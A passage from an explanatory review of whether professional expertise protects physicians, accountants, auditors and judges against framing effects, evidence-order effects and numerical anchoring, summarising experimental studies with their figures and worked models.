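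Tversky and Kahneman reproduce the wording of both versions. In the survival version, 90 of 100 people live through surgery, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years. The mortality version gives the same statistics as deaths, so 10 of 100 people die during surgery or soon afterwards and nobody dies during radiation. Of the 247 people who read the survival version, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality version, an odds ratio of 3.6.

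Gain wording made surgery more popular here, even though surgery carries the immediate risk and gain wording makes people avoid risk in the disease problem. Prospect theory can still explain the shift. In the mortality version, radiation reduces immediate deaths from 10 to 0, a change next to the reference point. In the survival version, the same advantage is an increase in survivors from 90 to 100, far from the reference point. With the square-root curve, the first change is worth 3.2 and the second 0.5. Surgery's advantage at five years grows instead, from 0.7 in the mortality version to 1.1 in the survival version.

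The shift went the same way in physicians, students and patients. Tversky and Kahneman add that it was no smaller for experienced physicians, or for business students with statistical training, than for patients. This is the right comparison for testing expertise, but they don't give separate figures. *Puzzle*, a short popular retelling, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read about survival and 50% when they read about mortality. If those figures are right, the physicians shifted by 34 points, compared with 26 in the whole sample. However, the retelling mentions only the one-month rates, so this comparison is not reliable.

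The physicians in this experiment were also choosing as patients rather than as doctors. A survey on preventive removal of the healthy breast asked physicians for a professional recommendation. Of those who read about an increase in mortality, 64% recommended the operation, compared with 46% of those who read about an equal decrease in survival (odds ratio about 2). The survey had no lay comparison group, so it shows that physicians are susceptible to framing in their own field, but not whether they are less susceptible than lay people.

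A much larger survey does compare physicians with laypeople. Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, cites it as evidence of framing in medicine. The researchers mailed a description of an imaginary drug trial to doctors and recently hospitalized patients, and 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients replied. Each person read the result in one randomly chosen format and rated whether the new drug, which had more side effects, was more effective than the old one. The table shows how many rated the new drug more effective.

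| Format | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survive with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug reduces mortality by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Between the survival and mortality formats, the doctors shifted by 16.5 points (odds ratio 2.0) and the patients by 15.1 (odds ratio 1.9). No difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the samples are large enough for this to be informative. If the formats went to equal numbers of people, the 95% confidence interval runs from doctors shifting about 9 points less than patients to about 12 points more. Medical training may reduce the effect slightly, but these results just about rule out its halving the effect.

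The "reduces mortality by a third" format produced by far the highest ratings, but this isn't strictly a framing effect, because the format leaves out the baseline death rate. A fall from 6% to 4% and a fall from 0.06% to 0.04% are both reductions of a third. Doctors have more reason than patients to notice the omission, yet doctors shown only the relative reduction rated the new drug 24 points higher than colleagues who had all the figures. The difference among patients was 18 points.

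Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached the same conclusion. Its review of ways to present risks found no differences between health professionals and consumers. The review also found little research on how these formats affect people's behaviour.

An earlier review of twelve randomised trials with doctors is the main source of contrary evidence. It lists clinical experience among several factors that reduced the impact of framing, along with the risk of harming the patient, costs and existing opinions about the treatment. Some of these depend more on the case than on the doctor. A physician who already distrusts a drug or fears its side effects has reasons that outweigh a change of wording. The reviewers also found many methodological shortcomings, and none of the trials observed real clinical practice. Experience may well help in some decisions, but the larger and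 more direct comparisons don't show that it does.

### Judges and intelligence agents

There is less evidence on judges. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked judges whether the parties to a lawsuit should settle. As Berthet explains, a plaintiff usually chooses between a sure gain from settling and the chance of a larger gain at trial, while a defendant chooses between a sure loss and the chance of a larger one. Prospect theory predicts that plaintiffs will prefer to settle and defendants to go to trial. Judges who considered the case from the plaintiff's side were more likely to recommend settlement than those who considered it from the defendant's.

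This is a looser manipulation than a change from "survive" to "die". A plaintiff and a defendant really are in different positions, and a judge might have good reasons to advise them differently. Berthet doesn't describe a lay comparison group either, so the result can't tell us whether judges are less susceptible than other people. (Judges have also taken part in better-controlled experiments with numerical anchors.)

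In a 2014 experiment, Reyna and colleagues found larger framing effects in intelligence agents than in college students. Fuzzy-trace theory allows for this result, although most people would expect the opposite. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice in making risky decisions reliably protects people from framing effects.

But the agents' experience may not be the cause, since they differ from students in other ways, such as age. Kühberger concludes, though, that age has at most a small influence on risky-choice framing. The finding about agents would be more convincing if other experienced professionals showed the same pattern.

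### Accountants and business problems

Reyna and colleagues tested for the framing effect in accountants, who ought to be good candidates for immunity. Certified public accountants pass numerical examinations, learn about expected value and keep up their training throughout their careers. The experiment compared 259 accountants, who had practised for 11 years on average, with 648 college students.

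Each person answered a disease problem and a business problem, one in gain wording and the other in loss wording. The researchers counterbalanced the order. They also told everyone that the numbers were exact, so that "$10 for sure" couldn't mean $9 or $11. This addresses David Mandel's objection that people may read the numbers in the disease problem as "at least" that many.

| Group | Gamble, gain wording | Gamble, loss wording | Shift | Odds ratio |
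|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 42% | 78% | 36 points | 4.9 |
| Students | 30% | 65% | 35 points | 4.3 |

The accountants took more gambles than the students under both wordings, but the wording moved both groups by almost the same amount (interaction p = 0.85). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the number of people who switched in each direction, runs from accountants shifting about 8 points less than students to about 10 points more. This interval is narrow by the standards of the field. Any protection from expertise is therefore probably small, and the much larger effects that the results for intelligence agents might suggest are also unlikely.

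The business problem is the most relevant test of domain expertise, since accountants know more about business than about epidemics. Framing effects were slightly smaller in this problem for both students and accountants, and the accountants' expertise made no detectable difference (p = 0.87). One could object that a gamble with stated odds is not really an accounting problem. An accountant's specialist knowledge of tax rules and the reliability of accounts isn't needed to compare two numbers.

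Doing well on a test of careful thinking didn't protect people either. The researchers gave everyone a three-question test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that comes to mind too easily. One question asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though 10 is tempting. The wording shifted choices by 19 percentage points among students with no correct answers and by 44 among those with three. Among accountants, the effect showed no steady trend across scores but was significant at every score. The accountants were also slightly more confident in their choices than the students.

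Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four preregistered Norwegian experiments with problems closer to people's jobs. One gave 271 financial advisers a choice between pension investments. Two others gave 237 people at a municipality and 239 at a hospital, most of them leaders, a choice about layoffs. The fourth gave 590 employees and leaders from many organisations a general problem about salaries. Loss wording raised the average preference for the risky option by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale in every experiment, or roughly d = 0.15 to 0.18.

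These effects are much smaller than the usual 0.6, but expertise is probably not the reason. Everyone answered the same problem in both wordings, one after the other, so they could easily notice that the numbers match. The effect in the general sample was also about as small as the effects among professionals given problems tailored to their field. Mayiwar mainly tested whether people decide differently for a client or colleague than for themselves, and found no clear sign that this changed the framing effect. That makes it a little less worrying that McNeil's physicians were choosing for themselves.

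### What reduced the effect

Specific training might reduce framing effects even if years of practice don't help much. Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020), in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, tested this in Argentina with second-year medical students and second-year residents. Participants answered a questionnaire on medical framing problems before and after a compulsory course covering probability, sampling and effect size. The course lasted a semester for students and two months for residents. Seventy-nine students and 93 residents gave complete answers.

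The title overstates the results. On a version of the disease problem, the students' odds ratio fell from 1.84 before the course to 0.85 after it, which suggests that the framing effect disappeared, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.93 to 3.65 before and 0.44 to 1.63 after). The residents' odds ratio hardly changed (1.67 before and 1.64 after). On a question about how well a drug worked, the attribute framing effect fell slightly among students, from d = 0.65 to 0.55, and rose among residents, from 0.71 to 1.03.

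Some of the reported reductions also come from mistaking a loss of statistical significance for a smaller effect. The difference between students' responses to probabilities and to raw numbers went from p = 0.03 to p = 0.11, but its size only fell from d = 0.45 to d = 0.40. Among residents, the same effect grew from d = 0.03 to d = 0.36.

Borracci and colleagues had no control group, so they couldn't separate the effect of the course from the effect of seeing the questions twice. They also tested people only once after the course, so the study doesn't show whether any benefit lasted. At most, the experiment suggests that a statistics course might reduce some framing effects for a while. It gives no reason to expect the course to help with attribute framing, the kind most likely to affect someone who grades answers.

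A more promising method is to have people work out the structure of the problem before they choose. Berthet describes an experiment in which management students imagined sitting on the board of a company that made paint-drying systems. Among students who simply read the problem and chose, 45.5% took the cautious option when the text emphasised gains and 9% when it emphasised losses. Among those who first drew a causal map, a diagram of how they thought the parts of the problem affected one another, 36.4% took the cautious option under either wording. Senior managers at a bank showed the same pattern.

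The groups were probably small, since all these percentages fit groups of 11 or 22 people, and the experiment needs repeating. It is still a useful contrast to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, in which telling philosophers to think carefully had no detectable benefit. People who draw a map end up with their own description of the problem, which is close to the standard form that Tversky and Kahneman thought would protect them, whereas people who are only told to reflect can keep thinking in the words they were given.

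Providing both descriptions is simpler still. Kühberger cites an experiment in which the sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. The cause could be the two words or the two numbers, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. In the drug survey, doctors and patients who saw every format gave similar answers, about 70% and 71%. Changing the description helps both experts and laypeople, and doesn't require anyone to remember a course.

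### When the wording carries information

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that people often aren't making a mistake when they respond to wording, although all of this assumes they are. Two descriptions can be true in exactly the same situations and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. For example, people tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full.

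The argument uses only Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the usual one, and a colleague knows which. She describes a treatment by its survival rate 80% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. Otherwise, she gives its death rate. Someone who hears "90% survive" should put the chance that the treatment is better at two in three, while someone who hears "10% die" should put it at one in four. Both have learned the same survival rate, but they have good reason to rate the treatment differently.

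Sher and McKenzie think the evidence for this is strong in attribute framing, where a speaker's choice of words often reveals how a number compares with what they expected. They are less sure about risky choices. A reader could take "400 people will die" as a hint that the speaker dislikes the sure programme, but the accountants' large shifts are hard to explain by hints alone, especially when the instructions stressed that the numbers were exact.

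For a reviewer, the argument applies only if the writer knew something relevant that the reviewer doesn't, and that knowledge affected the wording. A colleague's note that a treatment "still fails in 10 of 100 patients" may meet these conditions. A standard form that always reports failures does not, because its wording would be the same whatever the facts. A sales brochure doesn't either, because its writer would choose the flattering version of any number. An AI answer may or may not meet them, depending on whether its wording reflects the evidence or just repeats the phrasing of the question.

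Because of the last condition, a framing effect is harder to justify in specialists than in laypeople. A patient may not know whether 90% survival is good for a particular operation, and can sensibly look for clues in the surgeon's wording. A radiation oncologist who knows the usual recurrence rate for a treatment learns nothing from reading that the tumour "returns in 10 of 100" patients rather than that doctors "control it in 90". If her grade still changes with the wording, she can't defend the change as a reasonable inference.

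## The order in which evidence arrives: physicians, auditors and judges

Physicians, auditors and judges usually decide a case from a file of evidence rather than a single statement, and their conclusion can depend on which part they read last. Most experiments on order effects give all participants the same mix of favourable and unfavourable evidence, vary the order, and test for recency (the last items count for more) or primacy (the first items count for more).

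The order of evidence shouldn't affect a judgment if the pieces of evidence are independent and bear on the same unchanging fact. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by each piece's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the odds start even and two pieces have ratios of 3 and one third, the odds end even whichever piece comes first.

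### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is the usual explanation of why people depart from this rule. Smith (2009), in *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, quotes its formula for someone who revises an opinion after every item:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ₋₁ is the person's belief before the latest item and *S*ₖ is the belief after it. *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strong the person takes the item to be, and *R* is the reference point for judging it. When people evaluate whether a claim is true, *R* is zero, so items for the claim have positive strength and items against it have negative strength.

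Order matters because the weight *w*ₖ depends on what the person already believes. The weight is the person's sensitivity to evidence, a number from 0 to 1, multiplied by the current belief if the item counts against the claim, or by one minus the current belief if it counts in favour. So the more firmly someone believes a claim, the more evidence against it lowers the belief and the less evidence for it raises the belief. Ibrahim and Shehata call this a contrast or surprise effect in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*.

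Suppose an auditor gives a company a 0.5 chance of survival, has a sensitivity of 0.5, and reads one piece of good news and one of bad, each of strength 0.6. If she reads the good news first, her estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, to 0.65. The bad news then lowers it by 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6, to 0.455. If she reads the bad news first, her estimate falls to 0.35 and then rises to 0.545. The same evidence leaves her leaning toward failure if the bad news comes last and toward survival if the good news does.

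Algebraically, the gap between the two orders is the product of the two items' strengths, each multiplied by the sensitivity. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, whatever the starting belief. The gap should therefore grow as the opposed items get stronger, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that it does. An expert who reacted half as much to every item would show a quarter of the recency effect, though she might also be too slow to change her mind.

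In the model, people who judge only once, at the end, may instead take the first item as a starting point and make a single adjustment for everything else, which gives the first item more weight (primacy). But weighing many items together is hard, so when a task is complex people tend to update item by item in their heads, and recency returns. Hogarth and Einhorn held that complexity depends partly on how familiar the task is. Expertise could therefore reduce recency by making a file easy enough to weigh as a whole. The model gives less reason to expect this benefit when people must state a new estimate after every item.

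Smith reproduces Hogarth and Einhorn's count of 76 earlier results. Recency appeared in 20 of the 22 studies that asked for a judgment after each item, and primacy in 34 of the 54 that asked for one at the end. Seven of the nine that asked for a single judgment on a short series of complex items found recency. Hogarth and Einhorn designed the model to explain these results, so its good fit to them is not an independent test.

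### Physicians

Family physicians show recency even in cases they see all the time. For *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) sent a questionnaire to 400 randomly selected family physicians and received usable answers from 315. The questionnaire described a young woman with sudden pain on urinating. Her history and physical examination supported a diagnosis of urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. One group read the history and examination first, and the other read the laboratory results first. Both groups estimated the probability of an infection after each piece of information.

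Both groups' estimates started at about 68%, when the physicians knew only the patient's complaint. The physicians who read the history and examination last finished at 59.1%, and those who read them first finished at 50.9% (p = 0.03). This difference of about 8 points is close to the one in the worked example. If a physician prescribes antibiotics whenever the probability is above 55%, the difference is enough to determine whether this patient gets them.

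Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, gave more and less experienced family physicians the case of a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new and temporary neurological disturbance, and a normal brain scan. The physicians estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Both groups thought a transient ischemic attack less likely when the history of lung cancer came at the end of the case. Experience therefore did not eliminate this recency effect, although it might have reduced it.

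The physicians showed recency whether they gave one estimate at the end or several along the way. Chapman and colleagues count this against the belief-adjustment model because it predicts primacy for a single estimate. However, the model predicts this only for simple tasks, and a defender could call this case complex. The model would then fit the result but be less useful, since nobody could predict which effect would occur without first deciding how complex a case is for a particular physician.

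In *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1995) gave family physicians a patient's past medical history either before or after all the other information. The two groups differed markedly on the most likely diagnosis, and physicians gave the history much less weight when it came first. Compared with a Bayesian analysis, however, most of their error came from misjudging how probable the disease was to begin with, rather than from the order of the information.

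None of these experiments compared physicians with laypeople, so they leave open whether medical training reduces the effect.

### Auditors

There is more evidence about experience in auditing, where researchers have often compared beginners with veterans. The most common task is the going-concern judgment, in which auditors assess whether a company is likely to stay in business for the next twelve months. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, gave this task to 253 auditors at the German offices of a Big 4 accounting firm. All had at least three years of experience, and the average was nearly twelve.

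The auditors read a case about a struggling company, based on a real audit, and estimated the company's chance of survival. They then received good and bad news about it, with either the good or the bad news last. In the first experiment, 161 auditors read four items and gave a new estimate after each. In the second, 92 auditors read eight longer items and gave one new estimate at the end. The table shows how far their estimates moved, in percentage points.

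| Group | Change, good news last | Change, bad news last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone | +8.4 | −4.0 | 12.4 |
| First experiment, less sceptical half | +11.1 | −5.4 | 16.5 |
| First experiment, more sceptical half | +5.0 | −2.6 | 7.6 |
| Second experiment, everyone | +0.8 | −10.9 | 11.7 |

The 12.4-point gap is about 0.6 of the standard deviation of the auditors' final estimates, as large as a typical framing effect in the disease problem. The auditors understood the evidence but gave each item more weight when it came late. When the researchers later asked whether each item was good or bad news for the company, the auditors chose the wrong direction less than 2% of the time.

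Only experience in the steel industry, where the company operated, detectably changed the recency effect; years in auditing and rank did not. For each extra point auditors gave themselves on a seven-point scale of steel experience, the gap shrank by about 4 percentage points (p = 0.03), so an auditor three points above average would show almost no recency. Koch and colleagues see this as confirming a 1996 study by Trotman and Wright, which found that experience with the specific task reduces recency.

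That conclusion needs some caution, because steel experience was one of several background factors that the researchers tried, and it made no significant difference in the second experiment. Under the belief-adjustment model, familiarity should have been more likely to help in that experiment, because the auditors could consider the whole file before answering. But the second experiment also had fewer participants, so it could have missed a real benefit.

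The study is mainly about scepticism, but its evidence that scepticism helps is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers split the auditors in half by their answers to a questionnaire on how far they question evidence, suspend judgment and look for more information. The gap was less than half as large among the more sceptical auditors, but the interaction in the full analysis was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.087). Partners also scored no higher than junior staff on this part of the questionnaire, so if scepticism does protect auditors, they don't seem to gain it through long experience.

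### When experience helps auditors

Other auditing studies have produced conflicting results on whether experience reduces recency effects. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that experience reduced recency in individual auditors' judgments. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, gave auditors two positive and two negative items about whether a company's internal controls would prevent material errors. The experienced auditors showed no less recency than their junior colleagues.

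In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts asked tax professionals about ambiguous tax treatments, varying the order of the information and what the client wanted. Only the order affected experienced professionals, while only the client's preference affected inexperienced ones. This may be because experienced professionals relied more on the evidence, which protected them from the client's wishes but exposed them to the effects of its order.

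Kennedy, in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, found the clearest contrast between experts and novices. MBA students showed recency unless they had to justify their judgments to someone, while professional auditors showed none. Kennedy suspected that, because auditors' work is usually checked on the job, they behaved as if it would be checked in the experiment too.

Koch and colleagues offer a different explanation, that expertise helps only when it makes the whole task easy. Kennedy's eight items averaged about 13 words and came with no background story, whereas the eight items in Koch and colleagues' second experiment averaged 72.5 words and came with a set of accounts. Auditors can probably weigh eight short facts together, which MBA students find difficult.

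Earlier studies had varied how familiar the task was and found that familiarity could reduce recency. In *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2000) kept familiarity high and tested whether this benefit held under a heavy load of information. They ran one experiment with highly experienced partners and managers making a going-concern judgment, and another with 87 experienced insolvency practitioners. Experience did not reduce the bias in either experiment. This fits Koch and colleagues' explanation better than Kennedy's, since senior accountants should bring habits of accountability to a long file as well as a short one.

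Some auditing tasks don't produce recency. Monroe and Ng (2000), in *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments*, found no order effect among 70 auditors judging how prone a client's accounts were to error. They suggest that the auditors were cautious because underestimating that risk leads to a badly planned audit. *Primacy effects and the role of risk in auditor belief-revision processes* reports the opposite effect, primacy, in low-risk settings, where auditors made less use of good news that arrived late.

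Trotman and Wright (2000) called the results of this literature mixed, even after two new studies by Arnold and colleagues and by Monroe and Ng. Load and familiarity explain only part of the disagreement. Jensen and colleagues, for example, used only four items, and experience still made no apparent difference. The best-supported conclusion is that experience can reduce recency when the task is familiar and the file is short, but real audits usually involve far more than eight short facts.

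Recency may also be less of a mistake at work than in an experiment. If a bank refuses a company a loan in March and grants one in June, the second fact should count for more because it supersedes the first. *"Order Effects" Revisited* examined whether auditors respond to the dates of events or to the order in which they read about them. The auditors showed recency when the evidence was undated. They may have picked up the habit from files in which the last page is also the newest, but it still misleads them when the order is arbitrary.

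### Changing how people judge

Asking people to judge only after they have read all the evidence sometimes removes the recency effect. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado asked 159 laypeople to judge a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her two babies. Participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either side's evidence first. Some judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

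People who judged after every piece of evidence put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Among those who judged after each set, the order made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 93 people gave judgments after every piece of the first side's evidence but only one judgment on all of the second side's. Their final averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, which was also not a significant difference. These samples are too small to rule out a modest recency effect, but a direct test in the first experiment confirmed that the effect of order depended on how often people gave judgments.

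This matters in court because one side has to speak last. In England and Wales, the defendant may make the final representations before the verdict, whereas prosecutors in American federal courts get a final rebuttal. It is uncertain whether professional judges would respond as these laypeople did, but Chapman and colleagues' physicians and the auditors in Koch and colleagues' second experiment showed order effects even when they made a single judgment at the end.

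The same advice can backfire in sport. Smith showed ultimate frisbee players video clips of another player that showed the successful catches and throws either first or last. Players who gave one rating at the end rated the performer more highly when the successes came first, and their experience of the game made no difference. Rating the performer after every clip removed this primacy effect, although judging step by step can also cause the opposite effect, recency. An earlier study that Smith describes also found primacy in soccer players and coaches, at every level of experience.

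Checking the work afterwards has been more effective, at least in auditing. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self-review*, found recency in staff auditors' going-concern judgments and eliminated it with a simple self-review technique. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) found recency in experienced auditors who judged alone, but recency was no longer an important effect when auditors judged in groups. The students Kennedy studied also improved when they had to justify their judgments.

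Practice and instruction have done less to reduce order effects. In the 1993 experiments on inconsistent evidence, recency remained significant after training meant to help people understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues and were told the right answer after each attempt. Their judgments still depended on the order of the clues. This counts against the idea that experts outgrow order effects through practice, although a few laboratory sessions provide much less practice than a career.

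### The order of cases in a parole court

Order can also matter between cases, as it did when philosophers judged one moral dilemma after another. The most famous example from professional life is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 Israeli parole rulings by eight experienced judges. Two food breaks divided each judge's day into three sessions. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate recovered after each break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that repeated decisions may have tired the judges, and that tired judges fall back on refusing parole.

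This would be an enormous effect, but the cases were not in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each group. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The success rate would therefore fall during a session even if the judges never got tired or hungry.

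This criticism can't explain the whole fall. Even if every early case had a lawyer and every late case had none, those averages would produce a fall from 35% to 15%, but the observed fall was from 65% to almost zero. Danziger and colleagues also replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account.

Andreas Glöckner made a more damaging criticism in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. A sensible judge who expects a long case just before lunch will take the break first, so the last cases in a session will mostly be short ones, which tend to be refusals. Glöckner simulated judges who did this and found a similar decline in favourable rulings over the session, although a case's position did not affect any of their decisions.

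The simulation shows that the decline is not good evidence that the judges were affected, though it doesn't prove that they were unaffected. Even if fatigue caused the decline, the study would not show how one case affects the next, because a tired judge might be harsher whatever the previous prisoner was like. The study also had no lay comparison group. Randomizing the order of cases would help to separate these explanations. This is difficult in a court but easy when showing AI answers to raters.

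### Revealing the context later

Forensic examiners have responded to this problem by controlling the order of information. Suppose a fingerprint examiner is comparing a smudged mark from a crime scene with a suspect's clear print. If she studies the clear print first, she may start to see its features in the smudge. Hearing that the suspect confessed would give her another reason to expect a match.

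In 2015, Itiel Dror and colleagues set out a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first analyses the crime-scene mark alone and writes down what she sees, then looks at the suspect's print. She may revise her first analysis, within limits, but must record the change. Information that has no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession, stays hidden from her. In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka proposed extending the approach to expert decisions that don't involve comparing two samples. Experts would see the most objective and relevant information first and the information most likely to bias them last.

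This procedure sets an order in which the examiner's first judgment depends only on the evidence itself, but it doesn't make her less susceptible to order. It could encourage recency, because it requires judgments in stages, and order influenced the mock jurors most when they judged that way. The written record is therefore essential. If the examiner becomes more confident after seeing the suspect's print, a colleague or a court can read her original description of the mark and check whether it included the features she now relies on.

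## Numerical anchors: judges, valuers and physicians

Judges, valuers and physicians often see someone else's number before they settle on their own, such as a prosecutor's sentencing demand, a seller's asking price or a colleague's risk estimate. These numbers can be useful, but people also shift their estimates toward irrelevant numbers. Whether we should expect specialists to shift less than laypeople depends on why anchors work, and psychologists disagree about that.

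### Three theories of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman originally attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, adjust toward a more sensible value and stop too soon. A later version adds that they stop at the edge of the range they find plausible. Suppose a novice thinks a house could be worth anything from £200,000 to £400,000, while an estate agent thinks it is worth between £280,000 and £320,000. From an anchor of £600,000, the novice stops at £400,000 and the agent at £320,000. From £100,000, they stop at £200,000 and £280,000 respectively. Changing the anchor shifts the novice's estimate by £200,000 and the agent's by only £40,000, so this theory predicts less anchoring in experts.

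Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, points out that the insufficient adjustment model doesn't explain why plausible anchors affect estimates, since people have no reason to adjust from an anchor that is already inside the plausible range. The model also requires people to adjust in only one direction from an anchor, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they do.

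According to selective accessibility theory, when people consider whether an anchor might be the right answer, they think of facts that fit it, and those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, repeat an example from Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, who developed the theory. People asked whether the Mississippi is between 3,000 and 3,500 miles long may picture it running from the Canadian border to the Gulf of Mexico. People asked whether it is between 1,000 and 1,500 miles long may never picture the whole river. Both groups reject the range they were given, but they have different facts in mind afterwards.

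This theory explains why an anchor's meaning matters as well as its size. Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether Berlin's Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The number then had a much stronger effect on estimates of the gate's height than on estimates of its width.

Selective accessibility gives less reason to expect expertise to protect against anchoring. An expert knows more facts on both sides, but the extra knowledge doesn't help if the anchor mainly brings to mind the facts that fit it. That knowledge could even strengthen the effect, because someone who thinks harder about the anchor finds more reasons to believe it.

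Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed a third explanation, scale distortion, in which anchors change how people use the response scale but not what they believe. A judge might think an offence fairly serious whatever sentence the prosecutor demands, but translate "fairly serious" into five months after a demand for three months, and seven months after a demand for nine. Experts who use a scale every day should have a steadier sense of what its numbers mean, so this theory is compatible with less anchoring in experts, at least on their usual scale.

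Even judges' sense of their usual scale can shift. In experiments reported in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. The theory also predicts that anchors should matter less when the scale has fixed limits, but this prediction has little support. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), pooled 29 legal studies and found inconsistent results.

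### A simple weighting model

All three theories treat anchoring as a mistake, but using someone else's number is often sensible. A simple model can show how much weight an anchor deserves:

*estimate* = (1 − *w*) × *own* + *w* × *anchor*

*w* = own variance ÷ (own variance + variance attributed to the anchor)

Here *own* is the estimate a person would have made without the anchor, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. A large variance means the number could easily be far from the truth. If both numbers are unbiased and their errors are independent, this weighting gives the most accurate combination.

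Suppose a vase has a £100 price tag, and a novice and an expert each think it is worth £40. Both believe that such price tags have a standard deviation of £20. If the novice's own estimates also have a standard deviation of £20, *w* is 400 ÷ (400 + 400), or one half, and the novice says £70. If the expert's standard deviation is £5, *w* is 25 ÷ (25 + 400), or about 0.06, and the expert says about £43.50.

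Expertise helps in this example only because the expert is surer of her own estimate than of the price tag. If she trusts the tag as much as her own view, *w* is one half again, and she also says £70. (An expert who really believed both numbers were accurate to within £5 or so should be very surprised to find them £60 apart, and should start to doubt one of them.)

The model also lets us compare experiments. If people give a high and a low anchor the same weight, *w*, the two groups' average estimates differ by *w* times the difference between the anchors. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates 20 points apart, so *w* was about 0.36. It should have been zero, because a random number gives no information about the answer.

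The weights depend on how accurate people believe the numbers to be, which may differ from their actual accuracy. An overconfident expert will resist good anchors as well as misleading ones, so low susceptibility is desirable only when the anchor deserves little weight.

### Judges and prosecutors

Some experiments on judges use anchors that deserve no weight. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave legal professionals the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then gave a sentence of their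 own. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences.

Participants might have doubted that the number was random, so the researchers had another group produce it themselves. Junior lawyers threw a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their own questionnaires. The dice were loaded to give three or nine. When asked, 79% said the number was not relevant to their decision, but the higher number again led to longer sentences.

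Bystranowski and colleagues calculate effects of d = 0.71 for the judges and prosecutors and d = 0.80 for the dice experiment. These effects are large, but the samples were only 39 and 52 people. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.02 to 1.4 and 0.2 to 1.4, so the true effects could be much smaller.

Englich reports that experienced judges differed from junior lawyers only in feeling much more certain about their equally biased sentences. This counts against the weighting model, in which people who are more certain of their own view should give the anchor less weight. But stated certainty might be a poor measure of how firmly someone holds a particular number. The samples are also too small to establish that experience makes no difference.

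Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, who also ran the settlement experiment on framing, found anchoring in American judges. One of their experiments, with 116 judges, used a number from a baseless objection by the defendant. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated an effect of d = 0.42 for this experiment. In later experiments, the three researchers found that judges also anchored on an award from a television court show and on an amount in evidence they were legally required to disregard.

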